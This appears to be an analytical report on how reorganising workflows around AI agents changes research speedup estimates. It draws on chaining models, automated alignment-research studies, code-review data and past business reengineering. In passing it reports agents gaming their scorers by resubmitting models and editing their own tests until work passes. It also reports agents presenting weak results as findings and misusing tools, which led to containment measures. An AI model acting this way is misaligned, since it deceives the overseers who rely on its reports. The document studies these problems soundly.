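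Doing all three steps by hand takes 39 units of time. If each step is judged separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, which reduces the total to 35.4, a speedup of 1.10. Even if the third step took no time, the speedup would reach only 1.26. But if AI does all three steps as one chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The speedup is then 2.50, about twice the 1.26 ceiling for fixed tasks.

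The chain includes the second step even though the agent fails at it 70% of the time and a person does it faster. Chaining just the second and third steps would take 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for handling them separately. The second step belongs in the chain only because it connects the third step to the first, which would otherwise take a person 25 units. Someone listing the tasks that AI does better than people would miss this arrangement.

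Merging steps therefore has nearly the same effect on a timesheet as eliminating them. If e includes all work that people no longer do, e is 0.79 for this chain, because the first two steps took 31 of the 39 units. The repeated final checks add an n of 0.29.

Most of the saving depends on the generous assumption that a 4-unit check of the final output will reveal any mistake made in the first step, even though checking that step by itself takes 25 units. If the final check took more than about 9 units, handling the steps separately would be faster. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might need longer checks, but argue that chaining still saves time as long as the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own.

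The same trade-off applies to the 100-hour project, where coding, watching runs and analysis take 23 hours with agents. Suppose the researchers instead hand all three to an agent as one job and spend 5 hours checking each attempt. If 80% of attempts succeed, checking takes 6.25 hours on average and the speedup rises from 1.72 to 2.42. If only 20% succeed, checking takes 25 hours on average and the speedup falls to 1.67.

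### Why order and reliability matter

The order of the steps affects the speedup because only neighbouring steps can form a chain. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The easier steps each take 8 units by hand or 6 to check, with a 70% chance of success. The harder steps each take 6 by hand or 3.5 to check, with a 30% chance. When easy and hard steps alternate, using AI never saves time and the work takes 28 units. When the easy steps are next to each other, the agent can do both in one chain and the total falls to about 24.2. The speedup is 1.00 in the first case and 1.16 in the second, even though the time shares and the agents are identical, so time shares alone don't determine the speedup.

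The model also predicts that the speedup grows unevenly as AI improves. In a two-step example, AI succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard one with probability α¹¹. Below α = 0.50, the firm uses no AI. From there to about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step only, and the speedup climbs slowly from 1.00 to 1.35. Above 0.92, it chains both steps. The speedup doesn't jump at that point, but each further improvement in α saves almost thirty times as much time as before. At α = 0.95 the speedup is 1.89, and with perfect AI it is 3.50.

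Someone who observed only the slow stretch could reasonably conclude that perfect AI would give a speedup of 1.40, which is the limit if a person still does the hard step. Demirer and colleagues connect this pattern to the "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology brings little benefit until firms reorganise around it.

### Evidence that people use chains

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions on two datasets. The first consists of the tasks listed for occupations in O*NET, the catalogue that Tamkin and McCrory used. Earlier research had labelled which of these tasks language models could speed up, and Anthropic's usage data showed which ones people used Claude for. O*NET does not list tasks in order, so they used a language model to order them. The second dataset is a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, with 13,482 steps in 525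 groups. Practitioners recorded the order of these steps. Demirer and colleagues gave each step the AI labels of the O*NET task with the most similar wording.

The first prediction is that steps done with AI should appear in unbroken runs. The average run is 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the steps are in random order. But averages this low mean that most runs are a single step, so long chains are rare.

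The model also predicts that a step is more likely to involve AI if its neighbours do. Among 10,708 O*NET tasks, a task is 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or just after it does. The difference falls to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or activities, where AI use two tasks away makes no clear difference.

The final prediction is that people use AI for fewer steps when the suitable ones are scattered. In the business processes, a one standard deviation increase in scattering is associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. The O*NET data shows no detectable effect. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the order of O*NET tasks was only reconstructed by a language model. That is plausible, but the business data has a weakness too. Neighbouring steps often have similar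 wording, so they could match the same O*NET task and receive the same label. This would produce runs of identical labels even if nobody used chains.

The test results fit the model, but Demirer and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that chaining caused the patterns. The usage data also doesn't record when people checked the output, so someone who used Claude for three tasks in a row and checked each result would look the same as someone who delegated all three at once. None of the tests measures time saved, so a speedup such as 2.50 is only an illustration.

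### Where the chaining model could go wrong

The model assumes that failures are independent. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil several steps at once, a chain's chance of success is higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and the model underestimates the gain.

Whether repeated attempts are independent matters more, and chaining gives a larger speedup when they are. In the three-step example, the agent needs about four attempts on average, mainly because it fails at the second step 70% of the time. Suppose instead that it always succeeds at that step in 30% of projects and always fails in the other 70%. Retrying would then rarely help. If researchers try the chain once and handle the steps separately when it fails, the work takes about 30 units and the speedup is 1.3 instead of 2.5. Anyone estimating the speedup therefore needs to know whether agents fail at random or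 keep failing on the same problems.

The model also assumes that the final check catches every error. In the three-step example, about 74% of attempts are faulty. If the check misses one faulty attempt in ten, 22% of the results that pass will be wrong. The quality of the check matters more when a chain's success rate is low.

There may be no reliable way to check some research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. They say agents could therefore produce convincing results containing systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. In that case, a project that merges its steps would appear fast from the hours recorded, even though it hadn't achieved what it claims.

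Demirer and colleagues hold the list of steps fixed, so their model covers merging steps but not eliminating them. Someone or something still has to do the second step. If redesigning the project makes that step unnecessary, a chain of the other two takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.90), or 4.7 units, and the speedup is 8.3.

### Agents as alignment researchers

In two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents ran most of the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues claim in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They asked agents to find ways of training a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision.

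In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days trying to close the gap between a weak model's performance and the best a strong model could achieve, and they closed 23% of it. Nine agents then closed 97% of the gap in five more days. The problem was unusually easy to automate because it had a single score to improve. The agents' best method also gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

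The study directly tested keeping the old steps. When the researchers told the agents to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write the code, as a person might, they made much less progress. Agents left to themselves ran cheap experiments first and committed to expensive ones later. An estimate that speeds up each step but keeps the sequence could therefore understate what the same agents can do.

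*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar approach to ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to choose what to try next.

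| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problems, tests and rules | People |
| Checking that the tests are valid | People |
| Reviewing the literature | Four other agents |
| Choosing a direction and a method | The five research agents |
| Writing code and training the model | The five research agents |
| Approving each experiment | Monitoring agents |
| Scoring the result | An automated evaluator |
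| Sharing results | The five research agents, on a shared forum |
| Refining the best methods | People, as a proposed next stage |

People no longer have to read every proposal, watch runs or pass results to each other. But agents now do most of these steps, and few have disappeared. The remaining human work is mainly deciding what counts as success. For each candidate test, people read about 25 questions and 25 of the model's answers to confirm that the test measured the right behaviour.

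The workflow also shows why "handoffs and documents" is too broad a category to delete from a task list. In a trial on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read each other's results, and the share of the safety gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison uses single runs, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. The agents also had to write a short paper describing each method before testing it, which created more intermediate documents than a human team would normally produce. These steps still seem useful, but they take very little human time.

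Choosing a research direction may be less of a human bottleneck than it seemed. After the April study, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people still had in it. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving agents an experienced researcher's idea in 30 runs and letting them choose their own direction in another 30. The agents performed about equally well in both. But all of them had read human research on the problem, and people had already defined it precisely, so the result doesn't show that agents can decide which problems are worth solving.

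After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. This result does not measure research speedup. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison also leaves out the time people spent building the workflow and validating the tests. Without knowing how long that took, nobody can calculate A, e or n for the project.

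There is some evidence that the approach works on larger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, so they may exaggerate how much safer the model became.

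How much human time this workflow saves depends on whether people can trust its automated checks. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. In the later version, they refer more cautiously to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which people have to choose.

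One of those checks was too weak to detect a likely side effect. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed. But the test sample was so small that a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator would reject the method. The models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten by chance.

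## What new work do agents create, and what is lost with the steps removed?

After the reorganisation, the 100-hour project took 38 hours, a speedup of 2.63. That figure leaves out the work that agents create. Somebody has to write each agent's instructions, check its output, fix its mistakes, keep track of all the agents running at once, and stop them from damaging other systems.

The hours below are hypothetical. They show a project in which agents need little attention and one in which they need a lot.

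| | Little attention | Much attention |
|---|---|---|
| Writing specifications | 4 | 6 |
| Checking results | 6 | 10 |
| Repairing failures | 4 | 8 |
| Supervising several agents | 3 | 4 |
| Security and containment | 1 | 2 |
| All new work | 18 | 30 |
| Rest of the project | 38 | 38 |
| Total hours | 56 | 68 |
| Speedup | 1.79 | 1.47 |

With 18 hours of new work, the speedup is 1.79, close to the fixed-task estimate of 1.72. The fixed-task estimate doesn't account for the 20 hours of removed steps or the 18 hours of new work, but these two errors nearly cancel. An analyst who compared only the two speedups would probably conclude, wrongly, that the old task list was still accurate. With 30 hours of new work, the speedup is 1.47 and the fixed-task estimate is too high.

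New work also lowers the ceiling on speedup, at least until agents can do that work themselves. Removing steps had raised the ceiling to 4. Adding 18 hours of new work lowers it to 2.33, and adding 30 hours lowers it to 1.82, which is less than it was before the reorganisation.

### Specifications, checks and repairs

A researcher who writes her own code can settle the details as she goes, whereas an agent needs them in writing or has to guess. In Wang's example from chip design, an instruction to "preserve throughput" could refer to the rate in steady conditions, the average rate when traffic comes in bursts, or the delay when another component holds things up. An agent can choose the wrong meaning and use it for both the design and the tests, so every test passes even though the design is wrong. Spending less time on the specification may therefore just mean spending more on checking later.

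OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, states that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure leaves out failed tasks, which also took up people's time. In November, OpenAI reported that agents' unassisted success rate on tasks of this length had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October. Some of that rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, notes that agent work that looks finished can hide mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

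In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR warns against assuming that if agents need help half as often, people will spend half as much time helping them. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Suppose a project has ten failures, five that take 6 minutes each to fix and five that take 24 minutes each, for a total of 150 minutes. If a better agent avoids the five easy failures, the number of interventions halves but the labour falls by only a fifth. METR advises measuring the hours directly, including the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand.

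Checking is hardest when nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. They reviewed the literature, debugged faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, doing all the engineering themselves. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

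The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests, and then presented weak negative results as findings. One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

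The agents did months of work in under a week, which would look like an enormous speedup if judged by human hours alone. But the output was worth little beyond a few minor findings that interested the original authors, and it took experts on the exact question to determine this. Kirgis and colleagues say such grading takes days.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. However, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the papers. Stronger models have come out since, and a researcher at an AI company wouldn't normally leave an agent alone for six days. She would check on it after a few hours and tell it not to give up on its best idea. That would probably improve the result, but old breakdowns of researchers' time don't include this kind of supervision.

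### Supervising many agents

Researchers rarely run one agent at a time. If each agent works for an hour and then needs five minutes of a person's attention, someone who did nothing else could keep 13 agents busy. If each interruption took ten minutes, she could manage only seven. Better agents might run for two hours before needing help, but if their problems then took ten minutes to sort out, she could still manage only 13.

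By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if an hour of agent work needed just 4 minutes of human attention, supervision would take about 100 minutes of each researcher's day, or a fifth of it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that people can direct many more agents. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that going from one agent to three or four is still a large gain, but that few people would benefit from organising 30 or 40, because they'd have to come up with several hundred tasks a day. He offers no data for this judgment. Researchers can avoid some of the load by having one agent direct others, as OpenAI's researchers already do. Each person then deals with fewer agents, but nobody looks at most of the intermediate work.

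### Containment and training pauses

Agents can misuse the tools they are given, so companies have to spend time containing the agents. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

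No earlier study of researchers' time could have included this kind of pause. It is also hard to fit into the 100-hour calculation, because it takes up calendar time without adding hours to any particular project. If all research stopped for two weeks in a year, a research speedup of 1.79 would fall to 1.72. Measured over a single quarter, the same two-week stop would reduce it to 1.51.

OpenAI's pause did much less damage than that, because other research continued. When the company further restricted its new Astra models in August, the computing power used to train them fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers moved enough work to other models to make up about 85% of the drop. Research probably recovered less than computing power did, since the substitute experiments were presumably the researchers' second choice.

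Containment also needs staff. Between January and September, the working time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, through new hires and transfers from other work. Only the hours researchers spend guarding against the company's own agents count as new work created by agents, because alignment research is itself AI research and the company might have hired some of these people anyway. If one researcher in ten moved from the 100-hour project's team to containment, the speedup for the whole group would fall from 1.79 to 1.61.

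### More code and thinner review

The most detailed evidence on what happens to checking comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer called on engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year.

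They roughly managed it. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that rise reflects company-wide trends. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is still uncertain because the developers weren't assigned to AI at random.

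Total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by changing what counted as review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
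| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers would have had to comment on almost twice as many pull requests as they did to keep commenting on 39% of them at the new volume. The company avoided most of that new work by checking less. In the extended formula, this keeps n small and makes the speedup look better, because timesheets don't record the review that people skip.

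The share of pull requests that developers merged and the share they later reversed both stayed roughly flat, which is good evidence that skipping reviews did not cause a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the skipped reviews were useless, because almost any change gets merged when review is lenient, and some defects take longer to surface than the study lasted.

At the usage levels of April 2026, AI was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had written. If the bugs were new, some of the measured output was the repair of problems AI had introduced. There is some evidence against this, because after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a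 new feature.

Human review also seems to be declining at AI organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, for code with and without traces of AI. Pull requests with traces of AI also got human review less often, typically by 8 percentage points, but that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The gap may therefore reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat its code.

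Evidence on whether AI-written code takes longer to approve is mixed. He et al. found that it took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after controlling for author and size. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because people gave agents narrower tasks. Code can also be merged quickly because nobody else reviews it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

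### From code to releases

If checking and later steps delay the work, the gains should shrink between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. The results below are for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

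| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Lines of code rose far more, to about 17 times the previous level. Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude that human work later in the process holds back the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for human review. With an elasticity of 0.25, the earlier formula for uplift in value gives 1.83 for the 100-hour project, slightly above the fixed-task estimate of 1.72. This comparison is rough because stages of software production are not the same as research tasks, but it favours the lower half of the range from 1.72 to 2.4.

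The pattern has other possible explanations. Each release may contain more improvements than before, in which case 30% understates the gain. Much of the added code may also have come from Cadillac tasks, which people did only because AI made them easy. App store data offer some support for the second explanation. On four large marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

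### What the removed steps were for

Code review catches errors and also spreads knowledge, according to earlier research cited by He and colleagues. A colleague who reads a change learns how that part of the system works, so two people can repair it instead of one. An automated reviewer may find the same errors without spreading that knowledge. Some studies that He and colleagues cite link AI-written code to developers who understand less of it and feel less responsible for it.

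Delays from lost knowledge come later and irregularly, so they are easy to leave out of an estimate. In the 100-hour project, cutting meetings and handoffs saved 10 hours. Suppose one project in five then ran into a serious fault that took 50 more hours to fix because only one person had ever understood the code, and she was busy elsewhere. That would add an average of 10 hours per project, which would cancel the saving. An analyst who timed only a handful of projects could easily miss such a fault.

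OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at fixing such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve its systems. This looks like a gain, but the sessions may also have shown the team which parts of its systems confused people, and let new researchers hear how experienced ones tracked down a fault. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from losing the sessions, though harm would be hard to notice so soon.

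Training is the hardest of these functions to measure. The agents in Kirgis et al.'s study could do the engineering but couldn't judge when a result was good enough or when to abandon an approach. People plausibly learn this judgment by running many routine experiments and seeing what goes wrong, and companies now give those experiments to agents. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from software. Researchers cited by He et al. found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output was concentrated among experienced developers, and others they cite argue that heavy reliance on AI can erode such skills.

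Their own data don't show junior staff falling behind. Taking up AI was associated with 27% more pull requests for ordinary developers and 42% more for senior ones, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant. But pull requests measure how much code junior developers produce now, which is weak evidence of whether they will be able to judge an agent's work in five years. The loss also matters only if companies still need human judgment by then.

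### Could agents do the checking?

An obvious reply is that agents will take over the checking too. New work would then need fewer human hours, and it would matter less if people no longer understood the code, since they would seldom have to repair it. The software company that He and colleagues studied has already moved partly in this direction, and the share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise.

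In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents used the criticism poorly. They mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction, and they gave too much weight to the one outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

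Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, one error in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same errors. Wang warns that agents may share training data or rely on the same faulty specification, and that an agent allowed to edit its own tests can change them until its work passes. He recommends keeping the tests out of the agent's control, having someone else write the requirements, and using several different methods of checking.

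Those precautions take human time, but people can often reuse them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people validated the tests for each problem once, and agents then used them to score roughly 150 attempts. Where a good test exists, checking may add only a few hours to a project, however much the agents produce. Open-ended questions rarely have such a test. The experts who rejected the two NeurIPS papers were qualified to judge the answers because they had already spent months on the same questions.

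## What do past reorganisations show about estimates made beforehand?

The hours saved and added in the 100-hour project are invented. Organisations that rebuilt their work around earlier technologies can provide real figures, especially where there is a record of what managers expected beforehand.

### Ford's accounts payable department

In the early 1980s, Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. According to *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (Hammer, 1990), managers thought that streamlining the process and installing new computer systems could cut the staff by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, where five people did the same job. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as large as it should be.

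Ford's clerks received a purchase order, a receiving document and an invoice for each delivery, and had to match 14 items across them before they could pay. They spent most of their time on cases where the documents did not match. Ford got rid of the invoice rather than giving the clerks better tools for investigating these cases. The purchasing department entered each order in a database, and a clerk at the receiving dock checked the delivered goods against the database. If the goods corresponded to an order, the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque.

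Hammer reports that Ford cut staff by 75% where it introduced the new process. For the same volume of payments, the 20% cut in the original forecast means that each clerk handles 1.25 times as much work, and a 75% cut means 4 times as much. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 3.2 in work per clerk.

A timesheet would not have shown this. Suppose the clerks spent 60% of their time on mismatches. Software that doubled the speed of their investigations would have raised output per clerk by a factor of 1.43, and even software that resolved every mismatch instantly could not have raised it by more than a factor of 2.5. Removing the invoice also eliminated most of the routine matching. Ford found that it had to redesign purchasing and receiving as well, which a list of accounts payable tasks would have left out.

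These figures come from Hammer, who ran a consulting firm and wanted companies to redesign their work this way. The 20% was a management target that already included some streamlining, so it is only roughly a fixed-task estimate. The 75% covers only accounts payable staff. It leaves out the receiving clerks, who took on some of the checking, and the people who had to build and run the database. If Ford kept 25 of every 100 clerks but needed 15 more people elsewhere, the factor would be 2.5 instead of 4, which is still twice the forecast.

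Mobil Oil Australia later made a similar change. It had already installed SAP, a standard business software package, without questioning whether it needed invoices. The case study *How Mobil shed the paper-work hassle* reports that the company then found significant savings by largely eliminating them.

### Electric motors in factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how American manufacturers moved from this arrangement to electric motors between 1880 and 1930. His earlier memorandum, *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*, divides the change into three stages. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the long shafts. Next they split the machines into groups, each with a smaller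 motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they removed the shafts and gave each machine its own motor.

A factory that replaced only its engine could save at most what it had been spending on power. Electricity reduced the energy that factories needed, but Devine found that the greater output they got from the same labour and capital mattered more.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David attributed much of that gain to changes in how factories were built and run. Once machines no longer had to line up under a shaft, owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey ones in which materials moved more easily. Workers could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others.

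This change took about forty years. The first central power stations in the United States opened in the early 1880s, but David estimated that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half some two decades later. Many owners had steam-powered plants that still worked well enough, so replacing them was not profitable. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors. The exact share is uncertain because factories changed in many other ways that decade.

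A prediction made in 1900 that counted only the saving on power might have been roughly right for ten years but far too low for 1929. A research team can change its workflow much faster than a manufacturer can put up a building, so the forty years are a poor guide to how long AI companies will need. The order of events is more likely to repeat, with small gains while people fit the new technology into the old layout and larger gains after they change the layout.

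### How often reengineering failed

Hammer's approach became known as business process reengineering, and many companies that tried it in the 1990s were disappointed. The best-known failure rate comes from *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), in which Hammer and James Champy guessed that 50 to 70% of companies that attempted it did not get the dramatic results they intended. They called this estimate unscientific, but other writers repeated it without the warning. In 2011 the management scholar Mark Hughes examined five published claims that 70% of organisational change programmes fail, and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them.

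A 1994 survey by the consulting firm CSC Index, which had helped to launch reengineering, found that 67% of 99 completed projects had mediocre, marginal or failed results. But those labels depend on who applies them and on what each company had hoped for. A company that aimed to cut its staff by 75% and managed 40% might call the project a disappointment, although that is twice the cut Ford originally planned. Another company given the same label might have ended up worse off than before. An estimator needs to know how many companies were in each position, which the failure rates don't show.

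In *How to Make Reengineering Really Work* (1993), the consultants Hall, Rosenthal and Wade described companies that dramatically improved individual processes while their overall results declined.

Hammer's other main example, the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, shows how little a successful redesign can matter to a company's survival. An insurance application used to go through as many as 30 steps and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to one case manager, supported by software that helped people with limited experience make sound decisions. The average time fell to 2 to 5 days, and case managers could handle more than twice as many new applications as the company had before. In July 1991, a year after Hammer's article appeared, state regulators took over Mutual Benefit Life because of heavy losses on its property investments, which faster application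 processing could not prevent.

Hammer mentions another insurer where an application took 22 days to process, although people worked on it for only 17 minutes. Doing that work instantly would have shortened the process by about 0.05%. Removing the waits between departments could have eliminated almost all of the 22 days, even if the work still took 17 minutes.

### The productivity J-curve

Even a successful redesign can look like a failure at first. Suppose the team on the 100-hour project spends 200 hours rebuilding its workflow, which cuts each later project from 100 hours to 38. For simplicity, this example leaves out the new work that agents create.

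| Projects completed since the change | Total hours, including the 200 | Speedup so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 314 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 580 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 1,340 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 2.50 |

After three projects, the team appears to have lost time by using agents. After ten, its speedup is 1.72, the same as if it had kept its old workflow and used agents to speed up its tasks. An analyst who stopped measuring at either point would miss most of the benefit.

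Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Their argument is mainly about measurement. When a company adopts a major new technology, its staff spend time designing new processes and learning to use them. Statisticians count that time as an input but don't count the resulting knowledge as output. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while the company builds up this knowledge, and too high later, when the knowledge helps produce goods that statisticians do count. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting the error would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

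The J-curve can make a disappointing result hard to interpret, because a redesign can lose time at first whether or not it will eventually save any. In the example, the team can tell the two cases apart by recording the 200 hours separately and comparing the hours per project before and after the redesign. A project that takes 38 hours is a good sign even while the running total still looks bad. One that takes 95 hours after months of practice suggests that the redesign isn't working.

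The evidence on whether AI follows this pattern is mixed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a productivity paradox similar to those of earlier technologies, probably because higher revenue takes time to arrive. They also found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, which is another reason to expect small gains. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, instead found early productivity gains, which they attribute to lasting knowledge that workers acquire through experience and that makes their firm's production more efficient. The J-curve depends on the same kind of asset, but here it seems to have raised productivity sooner. An estimator therefore shouldn't assume that every reorganisation starts with a loss, or that an early loss will become a gain.

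### An experiment with 515 startups

Case histories can't show what would have happened without the redesign. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) addressed this problem in *Mapping AI into Production* with a randomised experiment on 515 startups in an online accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. They tested whether firms gain little from AI because they don't know where in their work to use it.

All the startups had the same access to AI. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, an enthusiastic summary of the experiment, reports that each received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools, and that founders attended three hours of technical training a week. The two groups attended different weekly workshops, each 60 minutes long. The 260 startups in the control group learned about general topics like identifying customers and testing business ideas. The other 255 studied companies that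 had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the workflow before and after.

One of those companies, FazeShift, automated the work of collecting payments from customers. The old process had eight steps, and clerks carried information between programs. FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and left only the unusual cases to people. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager working with AI could release features that used to require a team. But Gamma also took on the new work of creating tests to check whether the AI's versions improved the product.

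| Outcome | Startups that studied reorganisation, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 on average, compared with 6.1 |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No difference |

A fixed-task estimate would have predicted no difference between the groups, because they had the same tools and training, and random assignment made their work similar. The result is therefore good evidence that a firm's gains from AI depend on what its managers know about using it. Demirer and colleagues cite it as recent experimental evidence that information technology raises productivity mainly when firms also reorganise.

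The size of the gain is much less certain. The 12% increase in tasks is the closest measure to a speedup, and it came almost entirely from internal work such as building products and financial models. Founders did not hold more meetings with customers or investors. Revenue rose far more, by a factor of 1.9, but the largest increases were among the top tenth of startups, so that figure does not describe a typical one. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) also registered revenue as a secondary outcome in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. The primary outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of progress and whether the startup survived for six months after the programme.

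Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use of AI led to 0.85 more completed tasks and about 26% more revenue. These figures aren't separate evidence, because they are the main results spread over the 2.7 additional uses. Multiplying 0.85 by 2.7 gives the 2.3 more tasks, and compounding the 26% over 2.7 uses gives 1.87 times the revenue. The estimates per use are correct only if the workshops helped solely by prompting founders to find more uses for AI.

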